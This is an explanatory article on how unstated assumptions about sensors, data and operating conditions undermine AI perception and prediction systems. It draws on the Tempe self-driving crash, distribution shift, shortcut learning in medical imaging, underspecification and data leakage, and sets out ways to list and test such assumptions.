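# How AI perception and physical models depend on unstated assumptions about data and sensors

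## What an unstated assumption is and how it breaks a system

Machine perception systems use sensor readings to describe the physical world, such as where the road runs, how far away the next car is, and whether the shape ahead is a person. Physical models predict how the world will change, such as tomorrow's weather or the motion of an object that a robot pushes. Both give right answers only while certain conditions hold. A camera has to sit at the height its software was designed for, the air has to be clear enough to see through, and future storms have to resemble those on record. Engineers write some of these conditions down and test them. An unstated assumption is a condition that must hold for a system to work but that nobody has recorded or checked. A system can run for years on such an assumption, then lose much of its accuracy when the condition fails.

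### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one human operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The records show no sensor or system failure during the trip. Technicians had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

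The car watched the road mainly with cameras, radar and lidar, which remain the usual sensors of automated vehicles.

- A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction. It can read signs and traffic lights, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, and its useful range depends on how large and how visible an object is. The test car had eleven cameras.
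- Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, which gives distance. A change in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Radar works in the dark, though it shows shapes only coarsely. The car's eight units reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wide one.
- Lidar times reflected laser pulses and builds up a cloud of points dense enough to show an object's shape. A conventional unit measures position only, so the software has to work out speed by comparing successive scans. The car had one lidar on the roof, with a range of over 100 metres in every direction.

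Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. She becomes visible on the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
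| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Fully in the car's path |

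The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions the sensors had already measured, and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object in the class "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the object as new. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a stationary object at some moments and as a vehicle travelling alongside the car at others.

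A correct classification would have helped only partly, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than the design limit of 7 metres per second squared. For such emergencies, ATG had programmed a one-second pause before any braking because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because the design did not allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe.

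This arrangement depended on the operator watching the road, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed ATG's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. The crash therefore required several failures, including the software's assumption about crosswalks.

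It is still a clear example of an unstated assumption. ATG set explicit limits for its Tempe tests, which engineers call an operational design domain: a top speed of 45 mph, no highways, no heavy rain or snow, and no accumulated snow on the road. None of these limits concerned where people cross. Yet ATG's operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and their training prepared them for jaywalkers. People at the company knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed outside crosswalks, but the path-prediction software depended on the assumption that they did not.

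After the crash, ATG changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In ATG's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also included other changes, so the simulation does not show how much either of these two contributed.

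### The chain from scene to action

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a sequence of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. Splitting those stages further, into scene, sensor, signal processing, calibration, model, prediction and action, makes it easier to see where assumptions enter.

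Designers have to make assumptions about the scene, for instance that rain and fog will stay below some maximum. The sensor turns the scene into a signal, and designers assume that its lens will stay in focus and its mounting will stay firm. If the mounting wears, the camera can vibrate. Signal processing then turns the raw signal into measurements, and a mismatch in units is enough to make them wrong. In one example from Hodge and colleagues, a module calculates air temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

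Calibration determines each sensor's position and direction, so that readings from several sensors line up on the same object. According to the NTSB, ATG recalibrated about every six months and after replacing a sensor. This schedule assumes that the sensors don't move between calibrations.

The model, usually a neural network, interprets the measurements, for example by labeling a set of points as a bicycle. This assumes that the world resembles the model's training data. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a game engine. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. This is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine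 and failed badly in a real car. The textbook names no company and gives no figures, so the story illustrates how such a failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

Prediction estimates how the scene will change. In Tempe, it relied on an object keeping the same class from one moment to the next. Action turns the prediction into steering and braking, and at this stage ATG relied on an operator to take over in an emergency. ATG had at least recorded that assumption by writing the duty into its procedures. But NTSB found that ATG did not properly oversee whether operators were paying attention, although it had the tools to do so.

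### Training and deployment distributions

Two probability distributions can describe what goes wrong when the world stops resembling the training data. Each input *x*, such as a camera image, has a correct output *y*, such as the distance to the car ahead. The training data come from a distribution *P*(*x*, *y*), which specifies how often each pair of input and output occurs. In use, the pairs come from a distribution *Q*(*x*, *y*). Developers often assume that *P* and *Q* are the same, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Any difference between *P* and *Q* is a distribution shift.

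Either distribution can be factored in two ways:

*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) · *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) · *P*(*x* | *y*)

where *P*(*y* | *x*) means the probability of *y* given *x*. The common kinds of shift each change one factor and hold another fixed. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate them with an emergency braking system that works from camera images.

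In **covariate shift**, the inputs are distributed differently in training and in use, *P*(*x*) ≠ *Q*(*x*), but the relation between inputs and correct outputs stays the same, *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*). For example, developers train a system on daylight images and drivers use it at night. The correct answer for a car 30 metres away is still 30 metres, but the model was not trained on images this dark.

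**Label shift** occurs when the frequencies of the labels differ between training and deployment, *P*(*y*) ≠ *Q*(*y*), but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same, *P*(*x* | *y*) = *Q*(*x* | *y*). Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of near and far obstacles, and a certain blurred image arises twice as often from a far obstacle as from a near one. For that image, the model learns to assign "far" a probability of two thirds. In a city queue, where near obstacles are nine times as common as far ones, the odds of far to near become 2 to 9, so the obstacle is near in 82% of cases. The model still predicts "far", and the car brakes late. Cai and colleagues call label shift *target shift*, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the term *prior probability shift*.

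In **concept shift**, the distribution of inputs stays the same, *P*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*), but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes, *P*(*y* | *x*) ≠ *Q*(*y* | *x*). For example, when regulators change the safety specifications for vehicles, the safe braking distance changes too, so the same camera image now has a different correct answer.

Real changes seldom fit a single category. A car built for American roads and imported to Britain meets different vehicles, weather and road layouts at once. A shift can also occur within a vehicle's intended conditions. Hodge and colleagues mention a rare traffic sign that is present on the roads where the car is supposed to drive but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. The Tempe crash fits the scheme only loosely, because investigators traced the failure to predict the woman's path to the design of the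 path-prediction software as well as to misclassification. Hand-written rules can contain assumptions, as datasets can.

### Why a held-out test cannot reveal the failure

Developers normally judge a model on held-out data, which are examples from *P* that they kept out of training. The error rate on these examples estimates the model's error under *P*, with an uncertainty proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples. A larger test set therefore makes the estimate more precise, but developers can't use it to infer the error under *Q* without some assumption about how *Q* relates to *P*.

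Suppose that glare on a wet road at night makes a detector fail every time, and that such scenes make up 1 in 10,000 under *P*. A test set of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing none of them. If it contains one, the measured accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points. If the operator then sends the fleet to a rainy city where these scenes make up 5% of *Q*, the detector will fail on at least 5% of images, even though the test result was correct for *P*. If *P* contained no such scenes, no number of test images would expose the problem. For the same reason, many models can score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use, which researchers call underspecification.

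Repeated driving can also fail to reveal a weakness. ATG's fleet had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Given what the operators reported, those runs must have included some people crossing mid-block. But the software could handle a person it consistently classified as a pedestrian, so those encounters may have ended safely without exposing the weakness.

No method can guarantee performance under *Q* without an assumption about how *Q* relates to *P*. *Dive into Deep Learning* shows this with an extreme case in which the inputs under *Q* look exactly as they did under *P*, but every label is swapped, so that what used to count as a cat now counts as a dog. Someone who sees only the new images, without labels, cannot tell this case from one in which nothing has changed. Developers can choose an assumption and write it down, or rely on one without noticing.

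### Brittleness, ordinary error and attack

A detector is brittle if a small change in conditions makes it much less accurate. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians when its lens is dry but 60% when a thin film of moisture covers it. If the lens is wet for 3% of the driving time, the detector misses about 1.9% overall, so an average score would hardly distinguish it from one that is merely inaccurate and misses 2% in all conditions. The two differ a great deal on the road, because tracking software can often fill in an isolated miss from the frames before and after it, but the brittle detector's misses occur together and continue for as long as the lens stays wet.

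*Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) describes such losses as performance "cliffs" and reports that human operators find it extremely difficult to foresee which changes will cause them. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), the most acclaimed AI systems of the time failed orders of magnitude more often than safety-critical equipment is allowed to, even on data from the distribution their designers had in mind. The size of that gap applies to systems that are now six years old, but the distinction between these ordinary errors and failures caused by a change in the data still holds. Deliberate attacks, in which an agent chooses inputs to make the system err, are a separate problem that *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) calls adversarial shift.

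In driving, brittleness can also appear over time. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes objects that a detector reports only sporadically across a short video, although the input barely changes, which causes problems for the tracker that receives the detections. The changing labels in Tempe, between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", look like this kind of instability. A tracker that kept the woman's earlier positions might have tolerated it. ATG's tracker discarded them each time the label changed, so the system wrongly predicted where she was going.

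## Listing the assumptions before testing

Engineers can only test an assumption that they have noticed. Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system has to achieve, offers a way to notice assumptions. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out its logic in their 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*. In Zave's words, the paper treats the environment as "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

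### How a correct program can fail

The argument uses three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines from the paper. A requirement, *R*, expresses what the customer wants to be true of the world. A specification, *S*, expresses what the machine should do, in a form that engineers can implement directly. Domain knowledge, *K*, describes how the world is with or without the machine. The specification is good enough if

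*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

which means that *R* follows from *K* and *S* together. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that the deduction must work "with no further knowledge of the environment". An unstated assumption is therefore a missing premise. The deduction needs it, but nobody has put it in *K*.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, gives a simplified example from aviation. Reverse thrust slows a plane after landing, and it is required to work while the plane is moving on the runway and at no other time. The software cannot sense the runway, so it is specified to allow reverse thrust exactly when the wheel sensors send pulses. This meets the requirement if the sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

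In Warsaw on 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa plane touched down very lightly on a wet runway. The flight computer did not detect the landing, so the pilot could not engage reverse thrust. The plane ran off the end of the runway and two people died. Several factors contributed, but in Easterbrook's account the specification relied on a false premise, so software that followed it perfectly would still have failed.

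Neural networks complicate this scheme because nobody writes down their behaviour rule by rule. *RE for AI*, a technical report, treats whether an AI system meets its requirements as an empirical question, not a logical one. Trying to deduce that the system meets them is still useful, because each step that relies on a fact about the world gives the team an assumption to test.

### From operating conditions to data

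The first step is to define the system's operational design domain (ODD), the limits within which its makers intend it to drive. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) reported that engineers had no standard way to define the environment of a learned system. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has since published a standard for doing this in automated driving, ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). It applies mainly to vehicles that do all the driving themselves within set limits.

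The standard covers three groups of conditions: scenery, such as lanes, junctions and roadworks; the environment, such as weather, airborne particles and light; and moving elements, meaning other traffic and the vehicle itself. ISO's 2022 draft of *Road Vehicles* lets a definition include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only under certain circumstances. The definition for a motorway system might include dual carriageways, exclude snow-covered lanes and allow night driving only below 100 km/h. The draft also has a heading for objective boundaries. ATG's rule against "heavy rain" in Tempe would need a figure, such as millimetres per hour, before anyone could check it.

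An ODD mostly describes the world outside the vehicle. To find assumptions about the vehicle and its software, the team can go along the chain from scene to action and ask what must be true at each link. For a motorway camera, the questions might include:

- **Scene:** From how far away can a camera pick out a dark car with no lights?
- **Sensor:** How much dirt can the lens carry before the detector misses cars?
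- **Signal processing:** Does the exposure adjust quickly enough at the end of a tunnel?
- **Calibration:** How far can the camera move between calibrations?
- **Model:** Which vehicles and road markings are missing from the training data?
- **Prediction:** Do people ever walk on the motorway?
- **Action:** How hard can the car brake on a wet road, and how soon will the driver take over?

Specialists may leave out some assumptions because they seem too obvious to question. According to a University of Waterloo summary, a 1995 study by D. M. Berry found that a project needs people who are ignorant of its subject as well as experts, because the newcomers' "stupid questions" expose what the experts take for granted. Operators can help too. ATG's operators, for example, could have pointed out that pedestrians cross mid-block.

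The next step is to search for triggering conditions, circumstances in the world that set off unsafe behaviour although no component is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), covers this kind of risk, which can come from a gap in the specification or from the limited performance of a component. The standard's scheme sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
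| **Known** | The team has shown that the system copes | The team must fix the system or limit its use |
| **Unknown** | Harmless, but nobody has checked | The team has to search for these |

Engineers search for scenarios to move them from the unknown row to the known row. They can start from a weakness, such as a detector's need for contrast, and ask what would remove it, for example a white lorry against a bright sky. They can also start from a condition such as rain and follow its effects along the chain. Combinations matter too, because low sun on a wet road can dazzle a camera that works in either condition alone. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, which is few enough to review by hand.

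Nobody can show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain. According to ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights*, ISO 21448 requires proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that other unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely. For known hazards, ISO (2022) lists responses including modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing control to someone else.

The team can then write a data specification, which lists what the training and test data must contain, and a datasheet, which records what they do contain and how the team collected them. Comparing the two shows where the data fall short. For example, the specification might require 300 separate encounters with stopped cars in low sun. If the detector misses none of them, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of such encounters. Three hundred frames from a single drive would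 not support that conclusion, because they all show nearly the same scene.

Listing the assumptions is the least settled step. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Knauss (2025) reports that specifying training data is still an open challenge, according to recent surveys. Knauss proposes that engineers first draw a model of what causes what, then derive data requirements from it. For example, if the sun's angle causes glare and glare hides cars, the data have to cover a range of sun angles. The paper presents this approach as a vision for future work.

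### A register for a motorway camera

A register keeps the listed assumptions in one place. *Synergy between Machine/Deep Learning and Software Engineering* (2020) reviewed 891 studies and found that they rarely used the word "assumption" and that assumptions were hard to separate from requirements, risks and constraints. It also found that an assumption may hold for one dataset but not another and can change over time. Each entry in the register therefore needs a date and a software version.

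*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of an object classifier whose developers assume good lighting. It advises them to record the assumption, work out what hazards follow if it fails, monitor it during operation and prepare a response.

Some entries need a number. Suppose a car travels at speed *v*, its system takes *t* seconds to react and its brakes slow it by *a* metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

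*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 120 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 110 metres to stop. The camera therefore has to detect a stopped car from at least that far away. If fog cuts the detection distance to 60 metres, the highest safe speed with the same delay and braking is 86 km/h.

A register for such a system might start with these ten rows. The figures are illustrative.

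| Assumption | Evidence | Sign that it has failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sun glare:** the camera detects a stopped car at 110 m with the sun low ahead | Test drives at sunrise and sunset, scored separately | A large part of the image is pure white | Slow down and alert the driver |
| **Fog:** the camera detects a stopped car at 110 m | Tests at measured levels of visibility | Lane lines and cars appear only at short range | Slow to 86 km/h at 60 m; hand over below that |
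| **Camera height:** 1.40 m above the road, within 5 cm | Measurements with an empty car, a full load and different tyres | Lanes look more than 3% wider or narrower than on the map | Stop using camera distances until recalibration |
| **Camera direction:** the mount does not shift between calibrations | Vibration and temperature tests | The estimated horizon drifts over several drives | Recalibrate and inspect the mount |
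| **Lens dirt:** no dirt or water film hides the lane ahead | Tests with measured amounts of mud, salt and water | One patch of the image stays blurred as the car moves | Wash the lens; hand over if the patch remains |
| **Flat road:** the road ahead lies level with the road under the car | Height survey of every route | Distance judged from the road disagrees with distance judged from a car's size | Use the shorter distance; exclude the stretch if errors persist |
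| **Lane paint:** the lines are visible and mark the current lanes | Route survey, including worn paint and roadworks | Lines vanish, or old and new lines conflict | Slow down and hand over |
| **Standing water:** the tyres grip well enough to brake at 6 m/s² | Braking tests at several water depths | Wheels slip, or lights reflect off the lane | Slow down; exclude flooded lanes |
| **People on foot:** nobody walks on the motorway | None; drivers leave their cars after breakdowns | A person appears beside a stopped car | Drop the assumption; train and test with pedestrians |
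| **Driver:** takes over within 4 seconds of an alert | Trials with ordinary drivers, including distracted ones | The driver looks away from the road | Alert earlier and begin slowing |

The row on pedestrians shows that writing an assumption down can be enough to reject it. The rows that exclude something from the ODD need more care. Excluding a hilly stretch makes the flat-road assumption true wherever the system operates, provided the system can determine when the car reaches that stretch. A map can provide the location of a hill but not of a fog bank, so excluding fog works only if the system can detect it in time.

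### The regulator's questions to Tesla

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) asked Tesla similar questions about Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-supervised automated driving system, in a letter dated 2 July. The letter is part of an investigation into nine crashes in reduced visibility. Requests 6 to 8 in the letter can serve as a checklist for any camera-based system.

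Request 6 covers the role of cameras and other sensors in detecting and responding to objects, for each version of the system's strategy from 2020 to 2026. A change of sensors changes the assumptions, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next.

Request 7 asks which reduced-visibility conditions:

- may weaken the system's ability to detect and project a path forward;
- the system recognises and continues to drive in;
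- the system recognises and responds to by handing control to the driver;
- the system cannot recognise.

A condition that weakens the system without any warning is especially dangerous. In a register of assumptions, its cell for the sign of failure would be empty. A manufacturer can expose the system to fog, smoke, glare and dust and record whether the system recognises each one, though it can't list conditions that nobody has thought of.

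For handovers, NHTSA also wants to know how long the system takes to recognise the obscurity after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to decide, alert the driver and disengage. If a car at 120 km/h takes 1.5 seconds to recognise fog and sound an alert, and the driver takes another 3 seconds to respond, the car travels 150 metres before the driver acts.

In Request 8, NHTSA asks for the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed. It wants each figure for clear, well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight, along with measures of severity such as visibility range. If Tesla has no such figures, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change, and why. Detection and classification need separate figures because a system can detect an object early and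 still fail to classify it correctly, as happened in the Tempe crash.

Request 15 in the letter covers the datasets behind two updates to Tesla's failsafe software. NHTSA asks how many training, validation and test examples show conditions such as fog, glare and airborne dust, which a datasheet would list. These questions are not evidence of how well FSD performs in those conditions.

### Why an incomplete list still helps

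No team can list every assumption. Jackson points out that any general statement about the physical world may have unlimited exceptions. Easterbrook imagines mice stowing away in an aircraft's wheel compartment and making the wheels turn in flight by exercising on them. Meyer (2019) explains in *Are my requirements complete?* that checking doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would need a fuller description to compare the specification with, and would then have to ask whether that description was complete.

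Meyer accepts this objection in principle but replies that people can assess more limited kinds of completeness. A team can check whether every heading in ISO 34503 has at least one row in its register. The motorway register fails this check because it has no row for wind, which can shake a camera or push a car sideways. The team can also check whether each row has evidence and a sign of failure. After an incident, it can check whether a listed assumption failed or the relevant assumption was missing from the list. All of these checks require the assumptions to be written down.

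Checking assumptions takes effort, and Easterbrook advises assessing the risk of each exception before deciding whether to change the specification. For example, a wet runway justifies a redesign, but mice in the wheels may not.

### A trial on simulated braking

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of method on a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians. They wrote down the safety goal and the assumptions behind it, including that the pedestrian is visible. A program then generated driving scenes, favouring those in which the car broke a requirement, for example by hitting someone or braking late. The researchers kept only failures that occurred in plausible conditions within the intended domain.

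The pedestrian detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to trigger braking, even when its detection of adults was comparatively stable. In simulated fog set to 50%, it missed the children every time and sometimes detected adults late. The system had to get better at detecting children, because any reasonable operational design domain includes them. For fog, the researchers added explicit visibility limits, because the team had assumed visibility without saying how much the car needed.

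They also tested repairs. After they retrained the detector on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians, the collision rate in previously failed scenes fell from 100% to zero in normal weather. They caution that this result does not separate the benefit of their method from the benefit of retraining, which engineers could have tried without the method.

The trial was also small. The fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian, and five misses in five independent runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as low as 55%. The researchers applied their own method to one simplified system, so the trial does not show whether engineers at a car company would find the same gaps or how long they would take. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search is complete. Their experiments varied factors such as the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing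 and direction, so more runs of the same kind would not have revealed a problem with a dirty lens.

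## Checking the training data for hidden regularities

A trained model may depend on assumptions that aren't listed in any register, because it can use any pattern in its training data that helps it predict correctly. If nearly all the cars in the data are small, or nearly all the driving is straight ahead, the model can come to rely on that pattern, and an ordinary held-out test won't reveal it.

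### How a model learns a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned where the shapes appeared instead of what they looked like.

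At least three rules solve the original task. A network can go by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules also work on held-out pictures drawn at random from the same collection. People would call shape the right rule, but nothing in the pictures favors it over the other two.

A model learns a shortcut only if the data contains one, as when cows nearly always stand on grass, and the training method leads the model to use it. Training a classifier reinforces any feature that separates the classes, even if it isn't part of what defines the object. Image networks of that period relied so heavily on texture that they classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network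 could not have used the position of the stars, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

More data may not help. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities. For example, adding another million photographs of cows on grass would not weaken the link between cows and grass.

### A pneumonia detector that used the hospital

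*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a shortcut of this kind in medical images. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

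The researchers trained a network on images from Mount Sinai and NIH, then measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without pneumonia. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test images | Ranking based on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | X-ray | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | X-ray | 0.805 |
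| NIH only | X-ray | 0.733 |
| Indiana | X-ray | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | Name of the hospital | 0.861 |

The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone, and the last row suggests why. In the combined test set, over 90% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. Someone who knew only which hospital each X-ray came from could therefore rank the patients quite well by how likely they were to have pneumonia.

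A network can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One that the researchers trained to do this was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. It used a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but covering the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

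To test whether the pneumonia detector exploited this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. Each set had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and 5% of the patients overall had pneumonia. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The rise is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. The fall is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error for the two Indiana figures overlap.

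### Why equal scores can hide different rules

Even when the data contain enough information to learn the right rule, training may not find it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate underspecification with a simple model of an epidemic. In a population of *N* people, of whom *S* can still catch the disease, the number of infected people *I* changes at the rate

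d*I*/d*t* = *β*(*S*/*N*)*I* − *I*/*D*

where *β* is the transmission rate and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic nearly everyone can catch the disease, so *S*/*N* is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two values behind it.

For example, *β* = 0.5 and *D* = 4 give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, and so do *β* = 0.35 and *D* = 10. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 36%. In the simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude depending on the initial value of *D* used in fitting.

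A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, so training can reach many different solutions with the same test score. The random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other chance elements of training, affects which solution it reaches. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the seed. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs, on artificially degraded ones, and on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

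| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also barely predicted how well it would handle degraded ones, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have gained almost nothing there. On ObjectNet, two copies disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

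Those classifiers are old, but a larger model trained on far more images showed the same problem. Its 30 copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs. The standard deviation between copies was 0.1 percentage points on those photographs and rose to 1.9 when the researchers altered the contrast.

A change of hardware can also expose the differences. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For two of the copies, they checked how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two performed almost identically on the four types of camera in the training data but differed clearly on a fifth.

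As a check, the team can retrain the model with several random seeds and score every copy on the data slices and corruption tests that matter for the intended use. If these scores differ widely between copies, the ordinary test score is a poor basis for choosing one, and the team needs to test the particular copy it plans to install.

Copies that agree may still share a shortcut. If a shortcut improves the score on the training distribution, as identifying the hospital did for pneumonia, training pushes every copy toward using it. Comparing only a few copies can also miss an occasional failure. If one training run in five produces a model that fails at night, there is a 33% chance that none of five runs will produce one, and an 11% chance that none of ten will.

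### Splitting by place, time and device

A random split can put nearly identical scenes in the training and test sets, so a model can score well by remembering them. This is called leakage. Whether a split leaks depends on the task, as two driving datasets show.

The first, nuScenes, contains 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore. Its makers kept each drive within a single set, so that the same car in the same position would not appear in both training and test data. That split is reasonable for detecting cars, but researchers also used the dataset for online mapping, in which a model draws lane lines, road edges and crossings from current sensor data. The drives covered only about 5 square kilometres and returned to the same streets many times.

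*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the distance from every test sample to the nearest training sample. In nuScenes, 85% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 42% in Argoverse 2, a dataset from six American cities. The researchers then split both datasets by area, keeping a similar mix of districts in each set, and retrained the mapping models.

The mean average precision (mAP) of the best camera model, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes. mAP is scored out of 100 and reflects both missed and false road markings. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, the same model fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

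Two other results suggest that the scores fell because the models had memorized the training streets, not simply because the new test streets were harder. One model trained on the original split correctly drew a road edge that no camera could see. And when the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split, where the test streets were familiar, but by at most 0.7 on the separated split.

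The models kept roughly the same ranking after the change, so the old test was still useful for comparing them. It was less reliable for judging design choices. For instance, training a model to also estimate depth appeared more useful on the original split than on the separated one.

When data were collected can matter even at a single site. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on images from the collection used to train it, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution, which ran until January 2022. The two periods overlapped, so something other than time may have caused part of the drop. The researchers also redrew the training set 200 times to see how much the results depended on one particular split.

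The imaging device can also be correlated with the diagnosis. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell the departments apart classified every test image correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could use differences between the scanners to help predict pneumonia, even within a single hospital.

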